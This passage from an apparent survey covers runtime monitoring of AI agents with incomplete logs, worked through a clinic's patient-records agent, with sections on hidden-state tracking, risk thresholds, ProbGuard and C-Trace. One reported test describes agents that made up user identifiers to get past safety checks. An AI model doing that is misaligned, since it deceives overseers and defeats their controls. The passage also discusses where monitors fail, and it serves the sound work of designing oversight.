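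Kurz and Magg did not test how often agents would make this mistake. They argue that a realistic test would require a full deployment across institutions and that small prototypes could give misleading results. The clinics could reduce the risk by having a program outside the agent compute χ(τ) and recompute it before anything leaves the group.

Even a check at each call leaves a short gap between approval and effect. On Monday the emergency ends at 13:00, and a transmission that the monitor approved one second before then may reach the hospital one second after. The clinics would have to decide which time counts for R4. The time of approval is the practical choice, because the monitor cannot refuse the call after that.

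## Verdicts when part of the history is unseen

To apply R4, the emergency permission, a monitor needs the start and end times of each emergency. Suppose the duty manager logs the start but announces the end by phone. On Monday the emergency again runs from 11:00 to 13:00, and the agent sends the patient's record to the hospital at 11:05. This time it also sends an updated copy at 14:30, still without consent. The second sending breaks R2 because the emergency is over, but the trace doesn't include the end of the emergency.

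A monitor built from temporal formulas would let the second sending pass, because its formula for "in an emergency" stays true until an event ends it. Neufeld's defeasible program makes the opposite mistake when the beginning of an emergency is missing, because it treats every unreported fact as false. Both give a firm verdict despite a gap in the record. A more cautious monitor would keep every state that fits the observations and give a firm verdict only if they all lead to the same verdict.

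### Keeping every possible state

Bollig defines this approach precisely. Each event is a set of facts that hold at one step, and the monitor observes only some of them. Let obs(*u*) be the part of a trace *u* that the monitor observes. Two traces *u* and *u′* are indistinguishable if obs(*u*) = obs(*u′*). The monitor "knows" a statement, in a technical sense, if the statement is true on every trace that the system could have produced and that is indistinguishable from the actual one. For a rule φ, this gives three verdicts:

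```
satisfied   if the monitor knows φ
violated    if the monitor knows NOT φ
undecided   otherwise
```

If the model of what the system can do is correct, the actual trace is always one of the indistinguishable ones, so anything that holds on all of them is true of the actual trace. For the clinics, we assume that an emergency lasts at least an hour and that the workflow software does not open the release stage until any emergency has been over for an hour.

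The monitor needs to store only the set of states that the indistinguishable traces could have led to. When a new observation arrives, the monitor follows every transition from those states that would have looked like this observation, and collects the resulting states. The table shows this for the R2 state machine, where *C* means the care role without an emergency, *CE* the care role during one, and *V* a violation. The verdict in the last column covers only the latest sending, so it leaves out uncertainty about what the agent will do next.

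| Monday | Observation | Possible states | Verdict on the latest sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:30 | Agent enters the care role | *C* | None yet |
| 11:00 | Emergency begins | *CE* | None yet |
| 11:05 | Agent sends the record to the hospital | *CE* | Satisfied |
| 12:30 | Clock event | *C*, *CE* | Satisfied |
| 14:30 | Agent sends the record again | *CE*, *V* | Undecided |
| 15:00 | Release stage opens | *V* | Violated |

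By 12:30 the emergency may have ended, so the set contains two states. If the emergency is still going on at 14:30, the second sending is lawful and the machine stays in *CE*. If it is over, the machine moves from *C* to *V*. The release stage opens at 15:00, which means the emergency had ended by 14:00. This rules out every history in which the second sending was lawful.

The monitor therefore detects the breach half an hour late. R3's 72 hours still run from the sending, so the register has to backdate the new duty to 14:30. If the decisive observation had come on Friday, the deadline for reporting the breach would have passed before the monitor could detect the duty to report it.

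Tracking sets of states can take a lot of memory. A system with *n* states has up to 2ⁿ sets of possible states, and Bollig's construction gives the monitor one state for each set. The five-state machine has at most 32 sets, but a model of a whole clinic could have thousands of states. A monitor can save memory by computing only the current set as events arrive.

The method also assumes that the monitor's observations are correct. The survey by Dastani and colleagues distinguishes research on monitors that make errors from research on accurate monitors with a limited view. The difference matters here because one false observation can remove the true state from the set, and the monitor may then give a firm but wrong verdict.

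### Will a hidden breach ever come to light?

The verdict depended on when the release stage happened to open. If it had opened at 17:00, the monitor could have inferred only that the emergency had ended by 16:00, and the 14:30 sending would have stayed undecided.

Engineers can look for such gaps before they put a monitor into service. A system is diagnosable if the monitor will always find out about a hidden event within some fixed delay. Bollig illustrates this with four systems that normally emit a visible signal *p* at every step. Each may suffer one hidden error, and they differ in what the monitor observes afterwards:

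| From the error onwards, the monitor observes | When it can detect the error |
|---|---|
| *p* twice, then a different signal *r* forever | After two steps |
| *p* forever | Never |
| A blank at the moment of the error, then *p* forever | Immediately |
| *p* for any finite number of steps, then *r* forever | Eventually, with no upper limit |

The blank in the third system helps only if the monitor detects that a step has passed. If it recorded only the steps at which it observed something, the blank would not appear in the record and the error would stay hidden. Numbering the log entries would solve this in practice, since a missing number shows that something happened even if the entry is lost.

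The fourth system is not diagnosable in the usual sense, because no fixed delay is long enough. For a hidden error *e* and a delay of *D* steps, the requirement is:

```
ALWAYS (e IMPLIES after D steps, the monitor KNOWS (ONCE e))
```

To test whether a system is diagnosable with delay *D*, an engineer looks for two runs that look the same to the monitor up to step *k* + *D*, where one has an error at step *k* and the other has no error up to step *k* + *D*. If no such pair exists for any *k*, the system is diagnosable with delay *D*. Bollig states that a program can decide this in polynomial time, so the test is feasible for fairly large models.

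The clinics' system fails the test, as two runs show. In both, the emergency begins at 11:00, the agent sends the record at 14:30 and the release stage opens at 17:00. The emergency ends at 13:00 in the first run and at 15:30 in the second. Sending the record is a breach only in the first run, and later events may never reveal which run occurred.

One simple fix would be a report every midnight that lists when each emergency ended. The monitor would then detect every breach of this kind within 24 hours, leaving the agent at least 48 hours to tell the privacy officer. A weekly report would also reveal every breach, but often too late for the agent to comply with R3. The clinics therefore need a reporting delay well below 72 hours.

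The midnight report would also help honest agents, because if the clinics are sure to catch every unlawful sending by midnight, they can also certify a day without one. Bollig proves that, for a single monitor, being able to detect every error within *D* steps is equivalent to being able to confirm that an error-free run was error-free up to *D* steps ago.

Sometimes an organisation wants to keep certain events hidden from a monitor. If an outside company runs the clinics' monitor, its staff perhaps shouldn't be able to infer that a patient has seen a psychiatrist. Bollig calls a system opaque if the observer can never determine that a secret event has occurred. Checking opacity is PSPACE-complete, so it is probably much harder than checking diagnosability.

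### Combining monitors

If one monitor observes too little, an organisation can add others. Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, describe how Bulling and colleagues combined monitors to build "ideal" ones, which together can detect violations of a given set of rules. Criado and Such object that ideal monitors can be expensive or impossible to build. For example, traffic authorities put speed radars only at critical places because radars are expensive to install and maintain.

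What a group of monitors can establish also depends on whether they share their observations or only their verdicts. Bollig studies groups that share only verdicts and raise an alarm as soon as one monitor detects an error. In one example, every hidden error causes a signal that reaches one of two monitors. The group catches every error, but neither monitor can ever rule one out, because the signal may have gone to the other. The equivalence between detecting errors and certifying error-free runs therefore fails for such groups.

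Suppose two clinics share the patient-records agent, and each runs a monitor that records only that clinic's emergencies. When the agent sends a record without consent, neither monitor can determine whether the other clinic has declared an emergency that would permit it. Sharing the emergency logs would solve this, but sharing alarms would not, because neither monitor has enough information to raise one.

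According to Bollig, polynomial-time procedures can check whether a single monitor or a group of monitors will detect a particular hidden event. For an arbitrary temporal formula, deciding whether a firm verdict always remains possible is PSPACE-hard, even when the monitor sees everything.

### Reconstructing missing actions

Criado and Such infer the missing actions from the visible ones, without changing the monitors or the rules. In their main example, three robots move between six offices, and a robot may not enter an office that another robot occupies. Cameras cover only some of the corridors. Every robot makes exactly one move per step.

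At the start, robot 1 is in office *a*, robot 2 in *d* and robot 3 in *e*. In the first step the cameras show only robot 1, which moves from *a* to *b*. In the second step they show robot 3 moving from *a* to *b*. Robot 3 must therefore have moved from *e* to *a* in the first step, while robot 1 still occupied *a*, which was a violation that no camera recorded.

Robot 2 could have gone from *d* to *a* or to *e*, and both offices were occupied. The monitor can't determine which move the robot made, but either one breaks the rule. Criado and Such call this a "discovered" violation, as opposed to an "identified" one, where the monitor has determined the exact action.

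The paper proposes two algorithms. The exhaustive one lists every combination of unseen actions that fits the situations before and after the step and the actions the monitor saw. It then accepts only the actions that appear in every combination. This applies the cautious principle to actions instead of states. The number of combinations can grow exponentially, so the method works only for small systems.

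The approximate algorithm considers each unseen agent separately and lists the actions that agent could have taken. If only one is possible, the algorithm adds it to the record and repeats the search. If several are possible and all are forbidden, it reports a violation. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but it can miss conclusions that depend on which combinations of different agents' actions are possible.

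Criado and Such compared both algorithms with a monitor that uses only the actions it observes. They ran one set of simulations with the robots and another with randomly generated agents, actions and rules, where some actions were possible only if other agents did something at the same time. These are the shares of violations found in the small versions, which had at most five agents. The figures for the approximate method include discovered violations.

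| Share of corridors or actions observed | Robots: seen only | Robots: exhaustive | Robots: approximate | Random: seen only | Random: exhaustive | Random: approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 32% | 38% | 23% | 50% | 37% |
| 40% | 32% | 68% | 72% | 32% | 56% | 45% |
| 60% | 56% | 88% | 91% | 42% | 68% | 55% |
| 80% | 76% | 99% | 99% | 56% | 78% | 69% |

With cameras in 40% of the corridors, reconstruction more than doubled the share of robot violations found. The approximate method did slightly better than the exhaustive one in this setting because it also counts cases like robot 2's. The exhaustive method was clearly better in the random simulations, where the agents' actions depended on one another.

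The approximate method helps less when agents have more choices. In simulations with up to 250 robots, it raised the detection rate from 51% to 98% when the building had as few corridors as the simulation allowed, but only from 42% to 56% when a corridor linked every office to every other. A language-model agent that can call dozens of tools with free-text arguments is more like the robots in the second building. The clinics will probably learn little from reconstruction about what such an agent wrote in an unseen e-mail.

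Recovering missing events is more promising for the context, where few changes are possible. If the log lacks the role change at 09:30 but later shows the agent leaving the care role, the agent must have entered that role at some point. Similarly, if the emergency log accepts a new declaration only if no emergency is in progress, a second declaration at 16:00 on Monday proves that the first emergency had ended. The monitor could recover that missing event but not its time, so it still couldn't judge the sending at 14:30.

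Criado and Such's monitor also checks a rule only when the rule's condition is certain to hold, so it doesn't report a breach of a rule that was only probably in force. When a rule certainly applies, one observed action is enough to show that an agent has broken a ban or fulfilled a duty, but showing that it has respected a ban or neglected a duty requires knowing everything the agents did. For R3, the monitor therefore can't report a missed deadline if the agent may have told the privacy officer through an unmonitored channel.

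The method also needs a complete list of possible actions, with the conditions and effects of each. Criado and Such assume that every action has a fixed effect and that only the agents' actions change the situation. If an action is missing from the list, the monitor could report as certain a violation that never happened. For example, if robot 2 had been able to wait in its office, its violation would not have been certain.

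A discovered violation is also hard to act on, because the monitor cannot identify which of the possible violations occurred. Criado and Such suggest that a system with a presumption of innocence should assume the least serious one. That may be fair when choosing a penalty, but the clinics' privacy officer would need to know which record went to whom.

### Adding assumptions about the system

A monitor can also infer missing facts if it has more information about how the system behaves. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) shows how much a monitor's verdicts depend on the way it stores an unknown value. In the paper's example, a monitor adds up a computer's last three load readings, and the total may not exceed 15. The first reading is missing but must lie between 1 and 5. The next three are 4, 5 and 7.

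A monitor that stores only ranges puts the total after the third reading between 10 and 14. For the fourth, it adds 7 and subtracts the missing first reading, which gives a range of 12 to 20 and no verdict. A symbolic monitor calls the missing reading *x* instead:

```
Total after reading 3:  x + 4 + 5     =  x + 9
Total after reading 4:  x + 9 + 7 - x =  16
```

The unknown value cancels out, and the monitor reports a violation. The range-based monitor failed because it did not retain the fact that the value it was subtracting was the one it had added earlier. The same cancellation would help with a clinic rule that limited how many records an agent may send in any three hours.

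The drawback is that every missing value adds another symbol. Kallwies and colleagues prove that a monitor can compress its formulas to a fixed size without losing any conclusions if all the values are true or false, or if they are all numbers related by linear equations. For rules that mix the two kinds, they show that no fixed size is always enough. The monitor then either uses more and more memory or is sometimes undecided when a firm verdict was possible.

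Kallwies and colleagues tested their method on emissions data from two car trips. When they altered 20% of the readings by up to 7%, the monitor still reached the correct verdict on whether each trip was a valid test. But when values were completely unknown and the monitor had no assumptions, it reached no firm verdict. Adding the assumption that quantities such as speed and altitude change little between readings let it reach the correct verdict with up to 4% of the values missing. On heartbeat data, the symbolic monitor recovered after bursts of missing values, but the range-based one did not recover after the first burst.

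Assumptions can even let a monitor reach a verdict on a rule about events it never observes. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rule that requires a visible event *a* within the first 10 time units and no hidden event *b* in the first 20. The paper assumes that *b* never happens in the first time unit or within 10 units after an *a*. The monitor sees *a* at time 0, again between 6 and 7, and again between 15 and 16. Each *a* rules out *b* for the next 10 units, and together these periods cover the first 20. The monitor can therefore report at time 16 that the agent has satisfied the rule, even though it doesn't know exactly when the second and third *a* happened.

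An assumption may turn out to be false, so Cimatti and colleagues add a fourth verdict. Let *W* be the set of all complete runs that fit both the observations and the assumption. The monitor goes through these tests in order:

```
out of model   if W is empty
satisfied      if every run in W obeys the rule
violated       if no run in W obeys the rule
undecided      otherwise
```

A stronger assumption makes *W* smaller. Cimatti and colleagues prove that this can turn "undecided" into "satisfied" or "violated", and any verdict into "out of model", but can never turn "satisfied" into "violated" or the reverse. New observations have the same effects, so the monitor keeps a "satisfied" or "violated" verdict unless it later finds that the assumption was false.

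The clinics' example relied on two assumptions. The first was that an emergency lasts at least one hour. Without it, the monitor couldn't reach a verdict even on the sending at 11:05, because the emergency could have ended within five minutes. The second was the rule about the release stage, without which the observation at 15:00 wouldn't help the monitor reach any verdict.

The fourth verdict, "out of model", catches only some mistakes in these assumptions. If the release stage opened at 11:30, half an hour after the emergency began, no run would fit and the monitor would report "out of model". But if a nurse opened the release stage by hand at 15:00, while the emergency was still going on, the observations would be the same as those in the table. The monitor would then wrongly report the lawful 14:30 sending as a breach, because nothing in the trace would contradict the mistaken assumption.

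This is the main drawback of adding assumptions, since a monitor that stayed undecided would not have reported a violation. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) makes the general point for machines such as aircraft and cars. Any model of physics deviates from reality, so a monitor has to keep checking that the machine still behaves like the model, and a fallback controller has to take over when it doesn't. The clinics' assumptions are about people and office software, so they are likely to be wrong more often than a model of physics.

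The method of Cimatti and colleagues can also take a lot of time and memory. It stores sets of possible states with ranges of clock values, and the number of ranges can grow exponentially with the number of observations, even when the monitor sees every event.

### Changing the rule to fit the monitor

Criado and Such say that Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014) instead replace the original rules with an approximate set that the monitor can check with the observations it has.

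For the clinics, this means rewriting R2 and R4 without mentioning the end of an emergency. A strict version would allow the agent to send a record without consent only during the first hour after a declaration. A lenient version would allow it at any time after a declaration on the same day. Both need only the declaration and a clock. Here is how they judge four sendings without consent, assuming that the agent is in the care role each time and the emergency lasts from 11:00 to 13:00:

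| Sending | Original rules | Strict version | Lenient version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| 11:05 | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| 12:30 | Lawful | Breach | Lawful |
| 14:30 | Breach | Breach | Lawful |

The strict version catches every breach but raises a false alarm at 12:30. If the monitor blocks the calls it flags, a hospital may not get a record it needs for emergency treatment. The lenient version raises no false alarms, but it misses the breach at 14:30 and would miss any others until midnight.

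Criado and Such object that organisations often cannot change the rules they have to monitor, such as laws and contracts. The clinics can't extend R4 until midnight just because their log is incomplete. They could adopt the strict version as a house rule, since it forbids more than the law does, but breaking it would not always breach R2. A breach of the house rule should prompt someone to find out when the emergency ended, but should not by itself start R3's duty to report.

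The clinics could also run both versions and leave R2 as it is. A sending that the strict version permits was lawful, and one that the lenient version forbids was a breach. The strict version forbids the sendings at 12:30 and 14:30 but the lenient version permits them, so the monitor would report both as undecided, as a monitor that tracks possible states would at first. When the release stage opens at 15:00, a monitor that tracks possible states can go back and mark the 14:30 sending as a breach, but the two simplified rules cannot use the new observation.

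## Acting on the probability that a rule applies

A monitor that reports "undecided" about the 14:30 send still has to let the call through or hold it back. A set of possible states is little help here, because it doesn't distinguish a remote possibility from a near certainty. The monitor can instead give each state a probability and weigh how bad each mistake would be.

The probability guides the choice of action but doesn't affect the verdict. If the agent sends a record at a 1% risk and the patient turns out to live in region A, the agent has still broken R2, and R3's 72 hours started when it sent the record.

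### Updating a belief

A belief assigns a probability to each state that the agent and its surroundings might be in. Suppose the agent is about to send a patient's record to an outside laboratory without consent, and there is no emergency. R2 forbids this if the patient lives in region A and doesn't apply if the patient lives in region B. About 30% of the clinics' patients live in region A. The address file shows region B for 95% of region B patients, but also for 10% of region A patients. It shows region B for this patient.

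Of every 1,000 patients, 300 live in region A, and the file wrongly shows region B for 30 of them. The other 700 live in region B, and the file shows this for 665. Among the 695 patients with a region B address on file, then, 30 live in region A. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

```
P(A | file shows B) = (0.3 × 0.10) / (0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.95)
                    = 0.03 / 0.695
                    ≈ 0.043
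```

If the patient's insurer has a separate record with the same error rates, and it also shows region B, the probability falls to about 0.5%. This update assumes that errors in the two records are independent. If the insurer copied the address from the clinics, its record adds no information, and a monitor that counts it will estimate too low a probability.

When the state can change between observations, the monitor updates by first predicting where the system may have moved, then correcting the prediction with the new observation. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) gives the example of a plane about to land while a maintenance vehicle moves near the runway. The vehicle starts on the right and is equally likely to stay there or move to the middle. An imprecise sensor then reports "middle", which it does with probability 3/4 if the vehicle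 is in the middle and 1/3 if it is still on the right. The two possibilities have weights of 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 and 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, so the vehicle is in the middle with probability 9/13, or about 69%. The monitor needs to keep only this belief, not the earlier observations.

### What a breach and a delay cost

Suppose that an unlawful sending costs the clinics 100 and needlessly holding a lawful one costs 2. A member of staff can also phone the patient, which costs 1 and settles the question. The expected costs are:

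```
Send:   0.043 × 100  ≈  4.3
Hold:   0.957 × 2    ≈  1.9
Check:                  1.0
```

Holding the record is better than sending it, even though the sending is very probably lawful. Checking is better than either.

The threshold follows from the same comparison. Let *p* be the probability of a violation, *V* its cost and *H* the cost of a needless hold. Sending has an expected cost of *pV*, and holding has one of (1 − *p*)*H*. Holding is therefore better when

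```
p × V > (1 − p) × H,   which means   p > H / (V + H)
```

With these costs, the threshold is 2/102, or about 2%. A conclusive check that costs *C* is better than sending if *p* is above *C*/*V* (1%), and better than holding if *p* is below 1 − *C*/*H* (50%). The monitor should let the call through below 1%, ask for a check between 1% and 50%, and hold the call above 50%. Here are the three cases side by side:

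| Evidence | Chance of region A | Send | Hold | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File and independent insurer's record show B | 0.5% | **0.5** | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| File shows B | 4.3% | 4.3 | 1.9 | **1.0** |
| File shows A | 88.5% | 88.5 | **0.2** | 1.0 |

The threshold depends on *H* and *V*. If a delay could harm a patient, *H* may be larger than *V*, and sending would then be the better choice even at some probabilities above one half.

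Judging each action separately doesn't limit the total number of breaches. If the agent sends 1,000 records a week, each with a 0.5% chance of a breach, the clinics should expect five breaches a week, even though sending each record was the choice with the lowest expected loss.

### When some behaviour has no probability

The clinics can count wrong addresses, but they may have no figures on when a duty manager ends an emergency. Junges and colleagues developed a monitor for systems like this one that are partly random and partly unconstrained. They model the system as a Markov decision process, in which each state has one or more available actions and each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. A "scheduler" is any way of choosing among the actions, and they don't assume that some schedulers are likelier than others.

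Every state *s* has a risk *r*(*s*), such as the probability of a crash within the next few steps. The risk of a trace τ is the average risk of the state the system may now be in, under the worst scheduler:

```
R(τ) = max over schedulers σ of
       the sum over runs π of  P_σ(π | τ) × r(last state of π)
```

The monitor raises an alarm if R(τ) is above a threshold λ. Suppose the 14:30 sending concerns the patient whose file shows region B, and nobody has logged the end of the emergency. If the manager ended the emergency at 13:00, the chance of a breach is 4.3%. If the emergency is still going on, R4 permits the sending and the chance is zero. The monitor reports the higher figure, 4.3%, so nobody has to guess the manager's habits.

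Junges and colleagues present two algorithms. The first, forward filtering, updates beliefs as observations arrive. If the system is purely random, the monitor needs only one belief. If the system also has unconstrained choices, each choice can lead to a different belief, so the monitor has to track a set of them. The highest risk always occurs at a corner of this set, so the monitor can drop any belief that is a weighted average of others. Even so, Junges and colleagues construct systems with 2*n* + 1 states that leave 2ⁿ corners, which is more than a million beliefs for a system with 41 states.

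The monitor can't safely discard small probabilities to save memory. In one example, rounding a probability of 1/4 down to zero makes the next observation look impossible. The monitor also can't safely discard low-risk beliefs, because later observations may make one of them the riskiest.

The other algorithm, unrolling, takes the risk into account from the start:

1. Make one copy of the model for each observation in the trace.
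2. After the last copy, add a move from each state *s* to "bad" with probability *r*(*s*), and to "good" otherwise.
3. Whenever a run would produce an observation that differs from the trace, send it back to the start.
4. Compute the highest probability of reaching "bad" under any scheduler.

Step 3 has the same effect as repeating a simulation until it matches the record. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but its memory use grows with the length of the trace.

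Junges and colleagues ran both algorithms on simulated planes and robots, with 50 traces per model and a limit of one second per observation. The table shows how many traces each algorithm completed up to 500 observations, for five of the eight models:

| Model | States | Filtering | Unrolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing plane, simple sensor | 20,910 | 50 | 50 |
| Landing plane, more complex sensor | 41,820 | 0 | 11 |
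| Robot that must recharge, more complex sensor | 90,145 | 50 | 46 |
| Two robots, one with a hidden goal | 377,101 | 50 | 45 |
| Two robots, limited view | 2,161 | 1 | 49 |

Filtering handled the largest model in this table but failed on the smallest, because its success depends on how many states fit the observations rather than how many the model has. With another solver, unrolling completed all 50 traces for the second plane model. These experiments measured only speed. The traces came from the same models that the monitor used, so the results don't show how accurate the estimates would be if the model were wrong.

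The restarts in step 3 create loops, which can cause numerical errors. Češka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families*, avoid them by asking only whether the risk exceeds the threshold. If *G* is the bad outcome and *E* is the evidence in the trace, then for any scheduler that makes *E* possible:

```
P(G and E) / P(E) > λ   exactly when   P(G and E) − λ × P(E) > 0
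```

The program can compute the largest value of the right-hand expression without restarting any runs. For a model without loops, such as the unrolled model before step 3, this takes time proportional to the model's size. In tests on 318 benchmarks, the restart method with ordinary floating-point arithmetic gave wrong answers on 171, while the strongest version of the new method gave no wrong answers.

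### Learning the probabilities from an agent's runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) builds its model by watching the agent. A designer chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether the household agent is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each possible combination of answers is a state. The program counts how often the agent moves from one state to another. In the paper's example, the agent turned on the stove in 31 of the 184 steps that began with the stove off and the agent in the kitchen, a probability of about 17%.

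At each step, ProbGuard computes the probability that the agent will stay out of unsafe states, and it intervenes if this probability falls below a threshold θ. It predicts breaches instead of estimating whether a rule is in force, but its operator likewise has to choose a threshold and a response. Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, only ProbGuard applies probabilistic model checking to agents' plans.

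Wang and colleagues tested two responses on a household agent. ProbGuard either stopped the task or added a warning to the agent's prompt and let it try again:

| Response | Threshold θ | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
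| Warn and retry | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The warning is the best option only if an unsafe outcome is less than about three times as bad as an unfinished task. In the clinics' example, where the ratio is 50 to 1, stopping at 0.9 is by far the best option, even though the agent then completes only a tenth of its tasks.

In tests on a driving simulator, a threshold of 0.3 produced no false alarms and warned of a violation up to 15.84 seconds in advance. The false alarm rate was 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. A threshold that works well for one kind of agent may therefore be useless for another.

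Wang and colleagues learned each model from 30 runs. By their analysis, a formal guarantee for the household models would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. If an agent does something dangerous in 2% of its runs, there is a 55% chance that 30 runs contain no example of it. The method also assumes that the future depends only on the current state. If the designer leaves a fact such as "there is an unreported breach" out of the state, the model will make the same predictions for an agent that owes the privacy officer a report as for one that doesn't.

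### A violation probability for every action

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, a paper subtitled "Policies on Paths", propose that an organisation write all its rules as functions that return a violation probability. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Each policy *j* has the form

```
π_j(A, P, s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1
```

*A* is the agent's identity, *P* is its history in this task, *s*\* is the action it proposes and Σ is the shared state of the organisation, such as which agents have opened which data. An ordinary access list is a special case that depends only on the agent and the type of action and always returns 0 or 1. In the laboratory example, R2 would return 0.043 without consent and 0 with it.

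A policy engine combines the results into one score for the proposed action:

```
v = 1 − (1 − π_1) × (1 − π_2) × ... × (1 − π_n)
```

Depending on the score, the engine lets the action pass, steers the agent (for example by adding a hint or asking a person), or blocks the action and ends the task. Kaptein and colleagues also give the organisation a risk budget *B*. The aim is to maximise the useful work from all the agents while keeping the expected number of tasks that end in a violation at or below *B*. This addresses the problem of five breaches a week, which a threshold for single actions can't address. They leave open which tasks to stop once the budget runs out.

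The combined score is the probability of at least one violation only if the violations are independent. Suppose region A has a second law that forbids the laboratory transfer. Each policy returns 0.043, and the formula gives about 0.084. But both laws apply exactly when the patient lives in region A, so the true probability is still 0.043. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that many low scores can together block an action that no single policy would block. To avoid counting the same uncertainty twice, the clinics could first calculate the probability that the patient lives in each region, then work out which rules the action would break there.

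Some of the paper's sample policies don't return probabilities. One returns the highest sensitivity level of any data the agent has accessed, divided by the maximum possible level. If the agent has read data at level 3 of 5, any external message gets a score of 0.6, even if the recipient is entitled to the data. In an existing product the paper describes, the scores indicate severity, and nobody has compared them with actual violation rates. Using such a score in the cost formula would give a meaningless result.

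### Refuse, allow, ask or apply the strictest rule

Many systems skip the calculation and use a fixed default. One such default, refusing whenever there is doubt, suits actions that are hard to undo but can be delayed with little harm, such as sending a record for a routine test. Kaptein and colleagues recommend refusing when the policy engine stops working, at least where regulators demand guarantees.

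Refusals can also push an agent towards other violations. Dantas and colleagues describe a test of customer-service agents in which checks blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents made up user identifiers to get past the checks. A refusal is more useful if it includes a lawful next step, such as asking the patient for consent.

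Letting the action through and logging it makes sense when the risk is very low or someone can reverse the effect. Kaptein and colleagues recommend this approach for a trial period with new policies, during which the engine records its scores but doesn't act on them. The clinics can use the log to improve the policy, but not to retrieve a record already sent to the laboratory.

How much it helps to ask a person depends on how well that person checks the request. Kaptein and colleagues warn that reviewers under time pressure may approve whatever they see, and that many agents can produce more requests than people can read properly. In the laboratory example, a reviewer who costs 1 per request and approves everything raises the expected cost from 4.3 to 5.3. A reviewer who never refuses a lawful sending has to catch about four in five of the unlawful ones to do better than a simple hold.

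An agent can apply the strictest rule that might be in force without estimating any probabilities. If the patient may live in either region, the agent asks for consent, which satisfies region A's law and does no harm under region B's. This works well if the extra requirement is easy to meet. But if consent is slow to arrive, the agent holds every record that has any chance of belonging to a region A patient, even if that chance is 0.5%.

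There may also be no strictest rule. Suppose region B's law requires the clinics to give its health authority any region B patient's record within seven days of a request, and the authority asks for this one. If the patient lives in region A, sending the record is a breach. If the patient lives in region B, withholding it is. Let the missed deadline cost 40:

```
Send:       0.043 × 100  ≈   4.3
Withhold:   0.957 × 40   ≈  38.3
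```

Refusing is now the more dangerous choice, and the threshold for withholding the record rises from 2% to 40/140, or about 29%. A monitor that can only refuse when uncertain would miss the seven-day deadline. The seven days give the clinics time to phone the patient, so the monitor should hold the record at first and set an alarm well before the deadline. If nobody has confirmed the region by then, the clinics should send the record.

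### Objections to the numbers

The 30%, the 10% and the cost of 100 all need justification. An audit of a few hundred addresses would provide the percentages. The costs are a judgment that someone at the clinics has to make and sign. Someone who refuses to assign a number to a breach still has to decide how much doubt is acceptable, because no address file is perfect and the only way to avoid all risk is to send nothing. If the law requires a check before each sending, that requirement overrides the calculation.

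The numbers often don't have to be exact. With the same file and costs, phoning the patient is the best choice for any share of region A patients between about 9% and 90%. It also stays best if a breach costs 24 instead of 100. The clinics can check this before they argue about the precise figures.

When data are scarce, a monitor can use a range instead of a single number. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, 2026) learn an interval for each probability, which narrows as more data arrive, and report the highest risk consistent with those intervals. If the file lists region B for between 5% and 20% of patients who live in region A, the chance that this patient lives in region A is between 2.2% and 8.3%, and the monitor reports 8.3%. Checking is still the best choice across the whole range.

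In one of their tests, with two moving robots, a monitor that used single estimates understated the risk on almost half the traces, usually by a small amount, while the interval monitor hardly ever did. Skurka and colleagues prove that the interval monitor never understates the risk relative to an ideal monitor if the true probabilities lie within the intervals and the model has the right states. When they withheld some relevant variables in a test based on snakes and ladders, the interval monitor also understated some risks. On the largest models, every method's estimates were far from correct. To learn such intervals, the clinics would need past cases in which somebody had confirmed where the patient lived.

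Calibration is a harder problem. A score is calibrated if, for example, 4% of the actions that receive a score of 0.04 turn out to be violations. Kaptein and colleagues call the lack of calibration the central open problem of their framework, because calibrating the scores requires many logged runs in which someone has judged whether each action was a violation. Low thresholds make calibration harder because the monitor has to tell a 1% risk from a 4% risk. If someone reviews 100 actions with a true risk of 4%, there is about a 9% chance that they will find at most one violation. When a language model estimates the probability from free text, the clinics also need to measure how often it misreads the facts.

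Even well-measured error rates can become wrong if someone has a reason to change the evidence. The 10% figure describes honest mistakes in the address file. If a clinic that wants fewer consent checks starts entering region B for patients who live in region A, the monitor will keep reporting 4.3% until the next audit.

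## Tests on language-model agents

To measure how much wrong facts cost a monitor, Kahani and colleagues corrupted the input of C-Trace, their monitor for European data-protection law.

C-Trace labels each event with the categories of personal data it carries and the purposes it serves. It then checks four principles:

- **Consent.** An event that processes personal data needs an earlier consent event for the same purpose, unless the policy lists that purpose as a legitimate interest.
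- **Purpose limitation.** Every purpose has to be on a list declared in advance.
- **Data minimisation.** A tool call may carry only data that at least one of its purposes needs.
- **Erasure.** Once somebody has asked for erasure, no later event may disclose that person's identifier.

The purposes come mostly from a policy file that assigns one to each tool. An extractor finds the data categories by searching messages and tool arguments for patterns. If an event fails a check, C-Trace blocks it, or removes the unnecessary data and checks again.

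The tests used four agents that run on GPT-4o mini: a shopping assistant, an airline agent, a medical-records agent and a bank's onboarding agent. Each faced 400 attack dialogues. The agents carried out requests without refusing, so that the model's own refusals would not be counted as the monitor's successes. A separate program checked the resulting trace to determine whether the attack had succeeded. As a cross-check, a language model given the text of the law judged 251 of the violations. Its verdicts matched the program's on 88% of them, but on only 71% of those about consent.

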